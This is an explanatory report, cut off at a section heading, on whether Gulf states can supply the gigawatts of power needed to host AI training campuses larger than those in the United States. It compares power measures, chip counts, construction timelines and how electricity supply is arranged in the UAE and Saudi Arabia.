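# Gulf states and other power-rich locations as hosts for the largest AI training campuses

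## What a training campus is and how its size is measured

A training campus is a group of data-center buildings on one site, close enough for their chips to train a single AI model together. The largest campuses need as much electricity as a city, and developers in the United States struggle to get that much power to one place quickly. In May 2025 the presidents of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt (GW) campus in Abu Dhabi. In *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce called it the largest outside the United States. It is unclear whether a country like the UAE, with energy to sell and a government that pushes construction along, could host larger training runs than the United States can. The same question applies to Saudi Arabia, the hydropower regions of the Nordic countries and Canada,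 and a few other places with spare electricity.

A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW). The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*, puts a conventional data center at 10 to 25 MW and a large AI-focused one at 100 MW or more. Five gigawatts would therefore power at least 200 conventional data centers.

### Why one training run favours one site

A training run is one continuous computation that produces one AI model. In each step of the run, the chips process a batch of data and calculate how the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, should change. Then they pool their results, update the weights and start the next step. No chip can go far ahead of the others, so a slow connection anywhere holds up the whole run.

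In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, works through a hypothetical 10 GW training run lasting 100 days. The run would update its model about 1.8 million times, or roughly once every five seconds. If several sites shared the run and could spend no more than 5% of their time waiting, they would have to finish each exchange of data within a quarter of a second. For a model with 72 trillion weights, that would require a link of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, about 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic MAREA cable.

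This covers only the traffic between full copies of the model. Within each copy, chips also split individual layers and calculations among themselves, and they exchange intermediate results throughout the step. These chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* describes the wiring they need, which carries terabytes per second within a rack and 800 gigabits per second between racks, so that any GPU can reach any other at full speed. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to cross a kilometre of fibre, a negligible delay in a five-second step but a significant one for chips that constantly wait on one another. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the speed of light a key bottleneck.

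Splitting a training run across sites also has practical drawbacks. Long links between sites add points of failure, scheduling gets harder, and each extra site needs its own permits. Epoch AI thinks splitting a run is easier than most people assume, but it expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they can get them. This is why it treats the training of the most advanced models as a key driver of how big the largest data centers become.

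Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, works differently from training. Each request is independent and occupies a small group of chips for a short time, so an operator can spread the work over many sites. The think tank interface concludes that training-heavy clusters can go where energy is available and affordable, while inference-heavy clusters must be closer to users. By that reasoning, a remote place with plenty of power should be best suited to training.

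The U.S. Department of Commerce presented the Abu Dhabi campus mainly as regional computing capacity, from which American cloud companies could serve the nearly half of humanity that lives within 3,200 km. That is an argument for using the campus for inference. The wider market is also leaning toward inference. *The IEA Weighs in*, by currentclimatedp, quotes the IEA's 2026 conclusion that AI's energy use "has already shifted decisively from training to inference". Training has also become more varied. Besides the initial pre-training, Microsoft now counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, the last two of which are easier to spread out. A gigawatt of "AI capacity" may therefore not be used for any very large training run.

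### IT load and facility power

A campus's "power" can mean either its IT load or its facility power. IT load is the power drawn by the servers, network equipment and storage. Facility power is the power drawn by the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. For the two working buildings at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI estimated an IT load of 206 MW and a facility power of 288 MW in March 2026.

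Engineers express the gap as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy a facility uses over a given period divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. A PUE of 1.25 means that for every 100 units of energy that reach the computers, the site uses another 25 on everything else. For planning, the peak matters more than the average, because a site must have enough power for its hottest afternoon. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore uses a "peak PUE", facility capacity divided by IT capacity, and assumes 1.2 for large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others unless there is evidence to the contrary.

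Figures from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, show the effect of climate. AWS's *UAE Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives an average PUE of 1.25 for its data centers there in 2025, and its *Bahrain Sustainability Fact Sheet* gives 1.33. AWS reports 1.09 for Stockholm. At those ratios, a gigawatt of facility power would leave about 920 MW for computers in Stockholm, 800 MW in the UAE and 750 MW in Bahrain.

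Heat is only part of the explanation. AWS's *France Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives 1.35 for Paris, worse than either Gulf location, and the UAE figure fell from 1.36 in 2023 to 1.25 in 2025. Nvidia's latest rack system, Vera Rubin, may help further because it accepts cooling water as warm as 45°C, which according to the trade site Hashrate Index makes chillers unnecessary in most climates. But when the air outside is close to 45°C, as it can be in the Gulf, fans alone cannot cool water to that temperature, and the operator has to run chillers or evaporate water. The yearly average could therefore improve a lot while the summer peak, which determines how much power the site must secure, stays high.

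The official description of the UAE campus, "5GW of capacity for AI data centers", could refer to either facility power or IT load. If it means facility power, the computers would get between 3.6 GW (at a facility-to-IT power ratio of 1.4) and 4 GW (at 1.25). If it means IT load, the site would need 6.25 to 7 GW.

### From announcement to use

A campus goes through six stages: announced, financed, under construction, energised, filled with chips, and in use. Each stage has its own megawatt figure, and press reports often omit which stage their figure refers to.

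Announced capacity is what a developer or government says the site will one day have. It is easy to announce, and much of it is never built. *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), a review of very large projects by the data-center research body Uptime Institute, estimates that 51% of those proposed between 2021 and 2024 will shrink or not go ahead.

Financing is a hurdle at this size. Epoch AI puts the cost of a gigawatt of IT load at $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. The cost is about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so a 5 GW campus would cost about $150 billion. The IEA observes in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that such investments have outgrown company balance sheets, which leaves them exposed to changes in capital markets. A developer might also raise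 the money for the buildings but not for the servers and networks, which account for about two thirds of the cost.

Once construction starts, outsiders can check a claim against satellite images. Epoch AI adds a planned data center to its database only after construction has started, and only if the project has a significant chance of completion. Builders can still pause work, as Microsoft did in January 2025 on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

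Energised capacity is the power that is connected and available now, whether or not chips are using it. A project can fail to get power even with a customer signed up. Microsoft had arranged for the British company Nscale to supply a cluster of 23,040 GPUs in Loughton, near London, in early 2027. According to Lockwood, who keeps a public record of Microsoft's supercomputers, Microsoft cancelled in October 2026 because Nscale could not get power to the site before 2030.

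A finished building still needs its chips installed before it can start work. In March 2026, two more buildings at Abilene looked complete from above, but Epoch AI judged that they were not fully operational, although a regulatory filing had said one of them would be by then. Uptime Institute expects giant sites to use 50 to 80% of their power capacity even once they are running, partly because some of the floor space has no working equipment in it.

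It is easy to compare figures from different project stages by accident, and the results are misleading. The UAE's announced 5 GW is about 24 times the 206 MW of IT load running in Abilene in March 2026, but only about four times the 1.2 GW planned there. The date also matters, since a later entry for Abilene gives 824 MW of IT load. Industry-wide figures vary by stage too. According to slides by the IEA (2025), a large data center today uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, while the largest one under construction would use as much as 2 million and the largest one announced as much as 5 million.

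### Converting megawatts into chips

Developers of AI models want to know how many chips a site can run. Announcements that give both power and the number of chips allow a rough conversion between the two. Humain, the AI company of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, said in October 2026 that it planned to add up to 84 MW with about 27,000 Nvidia GPUs, which comes to 3.1 kilowatts (kW) per GPU.

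That average combines two generations of hardware. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) lists 14 MW for about 6,000 GPUs in HGX B300 servers and 70 MW for roughly 21,000 GPUs in next-generation Vera Rubin racks. That is about 2.3 kW per GPU for the B300 servers and 3.3 kW for the Vera Rubin racks.

To check this against the hardware, one can use the formula in Epoch AI's documentation:

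IT load = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The server power already includes the processors, memory and fans around each GPU, and the factor of 1.14 adds the IT equipment outside the AI servers. NVIDIA specifies 14.5 kW for its own eight-GPU version of the B300 server, or 1.8 kW per GPU, which the formula raises to 2.1 kW. Humain's 2.3 kW is a little higher, which rounding and some spare capacity could explain. The factor looks sound. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists up to 140 kW for a 72-GPU rack of the same generation, which gives 2.2 kW per GPU under the formula. Schneider Electric's *7,536 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB300)*, a design for a whole data hall of such racks, also comes to 2.2 kW per GPU.

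The power draw of a Vera Rubin rack is less certain. Nvidia publishes no figure, according to the cloud vendor Spheron, and the range in circulation, 190 to 230 kW depending on the operating mode, comes from a single analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes cooling for 227 kW per rack, near the top of that range. This is 3.2 kW per GPU, or 3.6 kW with the rest of the IT equipment. With that equipment included, Humain's 3.3 kW would correspond to a rack of about 210 kW, also within the range.

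The 70 MW figure fits the estimates of power per rack only if it refers to IT load. If it also had to cover cooling at the UAE's average PUE of 1.25, each rack would get under 170 kW, less than the lowest estimate. So Humain is probably quoting IT load, and the whole facility would need about 88 to 98 MW.

Two other Vera Rubin orders support the same conclusion. *AM Intelligence to Deploy One of Asia's First NVIDIA Vera Rubin Clusters* (Entrepreneur India, 2026) reports 30 MW for 9,000 GPUs in Hyderabad, the same ratio as Humain's. *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026) reports 140 MW for 27,500 of the same GPUs, or 5.1 kW each. Multiplying 3.6 kW by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 5.0 kW, so the Japanese figure is most likely facility power, though room for later expansion would also explain it.

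| Source | System or project | Power | GPUs | kW per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | DGX B300 server | 14.5 kW | 8 | 1.8 |
| GIGABYTE | GB300 rack | 140 kW | 72 | 1.9 |
| Schneider Electric | GB300 data hall | 7,536 kW | 3,456 | 2.2 |
| EconoTimes | Humain, HGX B300 | 14 MW | 6,000 | 2.3 |
| Supermicro | Vera Rubin rack | 227 kW | 72 | 3.2 |
| EconoTimes | Humain, Vera Rubin | 70 MW | 21,000 | 3.3 |
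| Entrepreneur India | Hyderabad, Vera Rubin | 30 MW | 9,000 | 3.3 |
| Supermicro | Block of 16 Vera Rubin racks | 5 MW | 1,152 | 4.3 |
| James | Japan, Vera Rubin | 140 MW | 27,500 | 5.1 |

As a working rule, a Vera Rubin GPU needs about 3.6 kW of IT load, or 4.5 to 5 kW of facility power in a hot country. One gigawatt of facility power in the Gulf would run about 200,000 to 220,000 of them, and 5 GW a little over a million. This rule will soon be out of date because each generation draws more power per chip and does more computation with it. For the same reason, Epoch AI converts all chips into equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip, before comparing sites.

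### What a host must offer

Megawatts and chip counts describe how big a campus could be. Whether a very large training run takes place there depends on power, construction, chips, security and a customer.

A training campus needs firm power, which the supplier can deliver at any hour and in any season, and it needs that power at one site. Construction has to keep pace, since a developer can't use a turbine until the transformers and buildings are ready. The chips are mostly American designs, so a foreign campus depends on export licences, the US Commerce Department's permission to ship controlled goods to a given buyer abroad. The campus also has to protect its buildings from attack and its model weights from theft, since anyone who copies the weights has the model.

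A campus's capacity doesn't show whether any customer wants to do one large training run there and can get enough of the site to do it. The U.S. Department of Commerce said that the computers in Abu Dhabi would be for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. If several such tenants divide the campus, a 5 GW site could be in full use while its largest training run draws only a fraction of the power.

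## How much power a single site in the United States can get

Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI owns the largest AI campus in the United States, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. At the end of November 2026 its computers could draw 1,246 MW, according to Epoch AI. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which the AI developer Anthropic uses, came second with 1,037 MW. Stargate Abilene had 824 MW and Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio had 676 MW. These figures cover only the computing equipment, and Colossus 2 as a whole needs 1,500 to 1,900 MW.

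### What the largest campuses are due to reach

By the time a foreign campus of several gigawatts could open, the American ones will have grown. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of IT load in megawatts. Hyperion is the only one of these campuses for which Epoch AI lists a further stage after 2028.

| Campus | November 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,531 | 1,531 |
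| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 1,925 | 1,925 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 824 | 824 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 | 2,263 | 2,263 |
| Stargate New Mexico | 0 | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 0 | 1,117 | 2,064 |

Even the current figures are approximate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) states that about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. The estimate for Abilene is among the best supported. Oracle, which owns the chips there, told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) adds the last two buildings from 1 November, based on how long the earlier ones took.

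The projections for Colossus 2 and New Carlisle are based on construction that is already visible. Colossus 2 needs one more building, whose roof was half finished in June 2026, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) projects that it will open in February 2027. At New Carlisle, Amazon is adding 14 buildings. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) projects them for March 2028, on the assumption that they will take 22 months, as the first 16 did from a similar stage of construction. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) puts the site's eventual draw at 2.2 GW, which is consistent with an IT load of 1.9 GW plus cooling and losses.

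Fairwater Wisconsin has the highest projected power for 2028, but the projection has a weaker basis. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW by late 2027, from four buildings of around a gigawatt each. The first building turned out to have an IT load of 369 MW, and Microsoft has since redesigned most of the site as nine smaller buildings. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now projects those nine for May 2028. Contractors were still grading the ground at the time of that estimate, and the date simply assumes two years of construction.

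Near-term projections can also be wrong. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reported in January that Prometheus would pass 1,360 MW by late 2026, again based on Epoch AI's figures. By the end of November, the campus had half that much IT load. Even if the January figure was for facility power, the campus was about 30% below it.

Hyperion could eventually become larger than all the others. In *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, the state agency Louisiana Economic Development announced an expansion to 5 GW of IT capacity but gave no completion date. According to iAfrica, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had earlier spoken of 2 GW by 2030 and 5 GW in the years after.

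The pace there depends on power plants. Entergy Louisiana, the local utility, expects to have two gas plants with a combined 1,508 MW running beside the campus by the end of 2028 and a third nearby in 2029. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) bases its estimates of 1,117 MW and 2,064 MW on those dates. To grow further, the campus needs seven more gas plants, which Meta has agreed to fund. As of March 2026, the state's Public Service Commission had authorised the first three plants but not the other seven (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *Meta's $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* puts the output of all ten at more than 7 GW, about what 5 GW of computers would need with cooling included.

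### Why power arrives later than the buildings

Developers can build data centers quickly. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to more than a gigawatt of IT load in 21 months at most, and New Carlisle took 32. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to the first gigawatt.

Power equipment and grid connections often take longer. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts the waits for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new lines on a scale of two to six years. At Hyperion, for example, the first three buildings were complete in September 2026, more than two years before Epoch AI expects the campus to start operating.

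A grid connection begins with a study, in which engineers model whether the existing lines and substations could carry the load a developer requests at peak demand, including when one line is out of service. For a gigawatt, the study often identifies infrastructure that must be built first. A new transmission line needs a route, land rights and permits along its whole length. The campus also needs a substation with large transformers that lower the line's voltage to a level the site can use. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* lists transformer shortages among the causes of delay.

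A site that already has some of this equipment can get power sooner. Abilene had a 200 MW substation from 2022, which was expanded in 2024 and could supply the first two buildings. The other six needed more, and the campus's 1 GW substation was still unfinished in January 2026. In Wisconsin, the grid has so far stayed ahead of construction. MISO, the regional grid operator, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load there in 2026, more than the first two buildings will use. The full campus would need about twice that, 2.7 to 3.2 GW of facility power.

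Developers are requesting too many connections at once. Some requests are for what GlobeSt calls "phantom" data centers, which developers have no firm plans to build. A utility can't easily tell these from real projects in advance, and each request may need a study.

Planned data center projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, according to the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published on 19 November 2026 and reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). In some of the main growth markets, data centers would need more power than today's entire peak demand if developers built everything they have planned, according to a Chinese news report on the outlook, 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). The IEA does not expect them to build it all.

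The IEA counts 93 large "AI factories" worldwide, with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026). That averages a little over 0.5 GW each. A campus of 2 GW or more is therefore unusual even among planned projects, and needs at least roughly four times the average power at a single site.

Local opposition can stop a project even when it could get enough power. OpenAI's partners planned a small Stargate site in Lordstown, Ohio, but Epoch AI reports a local ban on data centers there and gives no completion date for the site. Residents have also opposed the 1.4 GW Stargate site in Saline Township, Michigan. Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency* (2026) lists community protests, supply chains and regulatory delays as the main obstacles to expansion.

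### Generating power on site

A developer that can't wait for the grid can build its own power plant, usually with gas turbines. Four of the seven US Stargate sites that Epoch AI reviewed in April 2026 were to generate electricity on site, and of those four, only Abilene was also to use the grid. The four accounted for 6.6 GW of the roughly 9 GW planned.

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, used mobile generators and temporary turbines to start its clusters quickly. According to Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-center projects, mobile generators arrived at the first Colossus site in June 2024, and its first cluster started that September. For Colossus 2, the company brought 18 temporary turbines to Southaven, Mississippi, in the summer of 2025. The first 239 MW of IT load were running by October, eight months after land clearing began. Epoch AI suggests that the company may have put the turbines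 across the state line from Memphis to get approval sooner.

Other developers will find this hard to repeat on the same scale. xAI's rental of about 1,140 MW took up 67% of the order book of its main supplier, Solaris Energy Infrastructure. xAI also ordered 1.9 GW of much larger turbines from Doosan, a Korean manufacturer. Eco-Business reports that turbine orders for data centers rose by 70% in 2025. Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus* cites a global turbine shortage as a reason to doubt the forecasts for on-site gas. Developers that choose on-site gas to avoid waiting for a grid connection may have to wait for turbines instead.

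On-site plants also need spare generators, because a campus isolated from the grid can't draw on hundreds of other power stations when one of its own generators fails. The IEA estimates that on-site gas requires 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the demand it serves, according to Energy Central, so a developer would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators for each gigawatt of facility power.

This casts some doubt on the projection for Stargate New Mexico. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects an IT load of 1,750 MW. The campus is to run on up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, and Cleanview found no public plans to connect it to the grid. Adding 40% for cooling and losses, the projected load would use all 2.45 GW and leave no spare capacity. If the IEA's margin applied, the fuel cells could support only 1.0 to 1.6 GW of computers.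 The campus may need a smaller margin, because fuel cells come in many small units and a single failure matters less. Construction is at an early stage, with no buildings above ground by April 2026.

AI training adds to the problem because its power demand swings quickly as thousands of chips pause together to exchange data and then resume computing. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* warns that these swings can stretch the technical capabilities of on-site power plants. Batteries can absorb some of the swings, and xAI installed 168 of Tesla's large Megapack batteries at the first Colossus site.

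The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power at US data centers by 2030, but its satellite tracking shows many of the projects still in their early stages. The most ambitious, Fermi America's 17 GW campus near Amarillo, Texas, has stalled. Fermi America raised $746 million on the stock market for the campus, but by April 2026 the company had no tenant, no buildings and no chief executive, Energy Central reported.

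### The size a foreign campus has to beat

A reasonable threshold is 2.5 GW of IT load at one site by the end of 2030, within a range of 1.5 to 5 GW. An IT load of 2.5 GW requires 3 to 3.5 GW of facility power, and a campus in the Gulf would need close to 3.5 GW.

The central figure is slightly above the 2.26 GW projected for Fairwater Wisconsin, which leaves some room for campuses not yet started and so missing from Epoch AI's projections. Judging by Colossus 2, a company could break ground as late as 2028 and still pass a gigawatt by 2030. The central figure assumes that at least one of the three largest projects, in Wisconsin, Indiana and Louisiana, comes close to its plan.

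The low end of the range is firm because Colossus 2 has already reached 1.25 GW and needs one more building to get to 1.5 GW. The high end is Hyperion at full size, which would require regulators to approve seven more gas plants and Entergy to finish them years ahead of Zuckerberg's original timetable.

Power at a single site will almost certainly grow more slowly than the recent trend in computing capacity implies, so the trend alone does not justify a much higher threshold. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued until the end of 2029, the largest site would have about 57 million H100 equivalents, eleven times what Epoch AI projects for Hyperion. At Hyperion's ratio of power to computing, such a site would need over 20 GW for its computers alone. Even a campus at the 2.5 GW threshold would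 need 4 to 6 GW of generators to run without the grid, a large part of all the on-site gas power that the IEA expects in the country by then. Still, 2.5 GW is a working estimate, and one large American project finished early could raise it by a gigawatt or more.

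## How Gulf states would supply electricity to a gigawatt campus

To match the largest American site likely by 2030, a Gulf campus would need close to 3.5 GW of facility power. In Abu Dhabi, state-controlled companies buy the electricity, own most of each new power station, run the grid and supply most of the gas. A campus developer there deals mainly with one government, while an American developer deals with landowners, a utility, a state regulator and local residents. This can take years off some steps, but it does much less to shorten the wait for turbines, which Gulf utilities buy from the same manufacturers as everyone else. The UAE's grid is also small for a load of this size.

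### How a large load gets power in Abu Dhabi

Each emirate runs its own electricity system or belongs to a shared one. In Chambers' legal guide *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026* (2026), lawyers from King & Spalding explain how Abu Dhabi's system works. Published records seldom show how long each step of a project took, so any figure for the time saved is a rough estimate.

The state first provides land for a new power station as part of the contract for its electricity, and power lines mostly cross government land or follow corridors already set aside for utilities. In the United States, a developer has to buy private land and get it zoned, and the utility needs rights along the whole route of a new line. The Gulf arrangement probably saves a few months on the campus itself, but could save more than a year compared with building a long line across private land.

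The developer then needs a supplier. In Abu Dhabi, the state-owned Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC) is the only company that buys and supplies bulk electricity. Data centers sign long-term contracts with EWEC, which also forecasts demand and decides how much new capacity the emirate needs. When the government has chosen a campus, EWEC can plan for it without first sorting real requests from speculative ones, which could save another year.

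The drawback of a single supplier is that a dissatisfied customer can't switch to another. Gulf rules generally don't let a data center buy power directly from an independent power station, as American technology companies often do in the United States, according to Hundt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) in *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*. In Abu Dhabi, a data center operator can apply for a "self-supply" licence and build its own plant, but it then has to obtain its own turbines.

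When EWEC needs a new power station, it usually holds a tender. Foreign bidders take 40% of the company that will own the plant. The other 60% goes to TAQA, the state-controlled utility, or, for renewable plants, to Masdar, the state's clean-energy developer. EWEC commits to long-term payments, which makes banks willing to lend. An American utility has to persuade a regulator before it can build, as with the gas plants for Meta's Hyperion campus.

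Abu Dhabi has moved faster than usual to build power supply for data centers. Zawya's *TAQA and EWEC announce financial closing for the 1 GW Al Dhafra* describes a gas plant that TAQA owns outright, with a 24-year EWEC contract and a cost of about AED 3.6 billion ($980 million). TAQA began construction before closing the loans, a risk that a state-backed company can take more easily than a private developer. Starting early may have saved six months to a year.

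The plant's owner still needs an operating licence, an environmental permit, construction permits and civil-defence approval. Several authorities grant these, and a condition in one can force changes in another. But Abu Dhabi does not generally require public hearings on power stations or transmission lines. This gives residents little say, and it spares projects the local disputes that can stop them in the United States.

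TAQA Transmission, also part of the TAQA group, owns the high-voltage grid and would build the lines and substations for a campus. It is already expanding its network. MEED's *Large-scale IPPs drive UAE power market* puts transmission contracts across the UAE at $2.8 billion in 2025. Connecting a campus could take one to three years less than it would in the US if the American line were contested, but may be no faster than using an American site that already has a large substation. EWEC's contracts typically compensate a power station's owner if the grid connection is late, but this doesn't help a campus waiting for electricity.

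The last step is securing fuel. ADNOC Gas, a subsidiary of the state oil company, provides about 60% of the UAE's gas. An American developer can buy gas on an open market but may need a new pipeline to the site. The Gulf saves little time at this step, and its gas supply is tighter than commonly assumed.

### The Saudi version

Saudi Arabia works in much the same way. The state buyer, Saudi Power Procurement Company (SPPC), holds tenders for privately built plants and signs long-term contracts with the winners. Saudi Energy, formerly the Saudi Electricity Company, runs the national grid, which distributes about 97% of the kingdom's electricity. The state oil company, Saudi Aramco, supplies the gas. Special economic zones offer lower power prices and simpler permits.

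SPPC's battery tenders show the benefit of central buying. Hundt and colleagues report that SPPC offered four identical 500 MW / 2,000 MWh projects in November 2024 and that 33 bidders qualified. In April 2026 it offered six more of the same size. An American developer would negotiate such projects one at a time, each with its own grid study. The likely savings on land, permits and power lines are similar to those in Abu Dhabi, but they depend on the government treating the campus as a priority.

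### What a constant load would add

The UAE used 174.5 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to u.ae (2026), the government's official portal. Demand reached a record 33.7 GW on 4 August 2026. Saudi Arabia's grid is about twice as large. The trade journal MEES reports sales of 349.2 TWh for 2025 and a peak of 77.1 GW. A campus drawing a constant 1 GW would use 8.76 TWh a year, and one drawing 5 GW would use 43.8 TWh.

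| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, 2025 | 174.5 TWh | 349.2 TWh |
| Average demand, 2025 | 19.9 GW | 39.9 GW |
| Record summer peak | 33.7 GW | 77.1 GW |
| 1 GW as a share of yearly use | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 GW as a share of yearly use | 25% | 12.5% |
| 5 GW as a share of the peak | 15% | 6.5% |

Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, puts the full UAE campus at a quarter of the country's current electricity demand. That is right if 5 GW is the facility power and the campus runs at full capacity all year, using 43.8 TWh. If 5 GW is the IT load, the share is higher. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026) adds 18% for cooling and losses and arrives at 51.7 TWh, or about 30%. If the site used only 50 to 80% of its capacity, as Uptime Institute expects of giant sites, the share would be 13 to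 20% for 5 GW of facility power. If national demand keeps growing at its recent rate of 4.8% a year, 43.8 TWh would be about a fifth of it in 2030.

Judged by annual growth in electricity use, supplying a gigawatt campus is also much harder for the UAE than for Saudi Arabia. The UAE's consumption rose by about 8 TWh in 2025, and a constant load of 1 GW would use slightly more than a normal year's growth. Saudi sales rose by about 26 TWh in the same year, enough for almost 3 GW of constant load. Texas has a higher peak demand than either country. Demand on its main grid reached 91.1 GW in July 2026, according to the EIA (2026), the US government's energy statistics agency. Any advantage the Gulf has comes from how quickly it can decide to build, rather than from the size of its grids.

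### How much is spare in summer and winter

The UAE has about 48.3 GW of generating capacity, nearly 15 GW more than its record peak demand, but much of that margin is not available at night. Clean capacity was 13.8 GW in 2025 (Aletihad, 2026), made up of the 5.6 GW Barakah nuclear plant and 8.2 GW of other sources, mostly solar. Without that 8.2 GW, the country has about 40 GW, roughly 6.4 GW above the peak.

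Dubai owns a large part of this reserve. The *Annual Statistics Booklet 2025* from DEWA, Dubai's utility, lists 14.1 GW of non-solar plant against a peak of 11.4 GW, a margin of 2.7 GW. Independent power stations in Dubai may sell only to DEWA. The rest of the country has a margin of just under 4 GW, some of which it needs for breakdowns. Solar helps on summer afternoons, so this figure somewhat understates what is available at the peak. Abu Dhabi could probably fit a 1 GW campus into its existing system, but a 5 GW campus would need new power stations.

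Supplying a campus is much easier in winter because air conditioning drives the summer peak. At midday on 20 December 2022, demand on EWEC's system was 8.6 GW, according to Energy Connects' *EWEC announces over 60% of the total power demand delivered from renewable*. That year's peak was 16.4 GW, according to MEES. If the whole UAE follows the same pattern, its winter demand is around 17 to 18 GW. Saudi winter demand must also fall below the yearly average of 40 GW, which is about half the peak.

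For several months a year, then, existing plants could supply even a 5 GW campus. An operator willing to cut back on the hottest days could connect sooner, but its power would not be firm if training had to pause every August afternoon. A large campus could also strain the grid in winter. Five gigawatts would equal 58% of EWEC's demand on that December day, so sudden swings in the chips' consumption would be far harder to absorb than in Texas.

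Official forecasts do not yet include such a load. Wood Mackenzie's *UAE data centre power demand to double by 2030* projects that the UAE's data centers will use just over 6 TWh in 2030, up from 3 TWh in 2025. A one-gigawatt campus running at full load all year would use more than that. In May 2025 the energy minister, Suhail al-Mazrouei, said of the growth in demand, "It's overwhelming. I can tell you, even for a country like us" (Argus, *UAE warns of power crunch as data-demand soars*, 2025).

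### Gas turbines

Open-cycle gas plants are the quickest to build. They burn gas in a turbine and release the hot exhaust. MEED's *AI accelerates UAE power generation projects sector* describes Al Dhafra as an open-cycle plant and dates its construction contract to April 2025. Combined-cycle plants use the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, so they get more electricity from each unit of gas but take longer to build.

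Taweelah C, Abu Dhabi's next large combined-cycle plant, is running late. EWEC's plan for 2024 to 2037 called for 2.5 GW of such capacity by 2028 (Zawya's *EWEC forecasts nearly emissions free water production by 2031*). But the consortium signed its power contract only in June 2026, and MEED's *Consortium signs PPA for Taweelah C power plant* (2026) gives 2029 as the start of commercial operation. Construction alone should take 32 months (Zawya's *Chinese group bags $1.7bln EPC contract for 2.6GW Taweelah C IPP*). The 2.6 GW plant, which has a total cost of $2.1 billion, secured its financing in November 2026 (Enerdata's *2.6 GW Taweelah C gas-fired power project (UAE) reaches financial close*, 2026).

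Hyperion's first three gas plants in Louisiana are due in 2028 and 2029, which is about the same pace as in Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi's system doesn't obviously get large gas plants built faster than an American state does when the state wants a campus and its regulator cooperates.

The worldwide queue for turbines affects both. Siemens Energy, which also sells to American utilities, will supply the turbines for Taweelah C (Mishra, 2026, *Siemens Energy chosen for 2.6GW Taweelah C turbine supply*). A state can improve its place in the queue by ordering early. EtihadWE, the federal utility for the northern emirates, has reserved turbines for a planned 2.6 GW plant in Ajman (MEED, 2026, *EtihadWE reserves turbines for 2.6GW Ajman plant*). But rich American companies can also order early, as xAI did with Doosan. Gas turbines also produce less power in hot air, so Gulf buyers get less from each one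 in summer.

### The supply of gas

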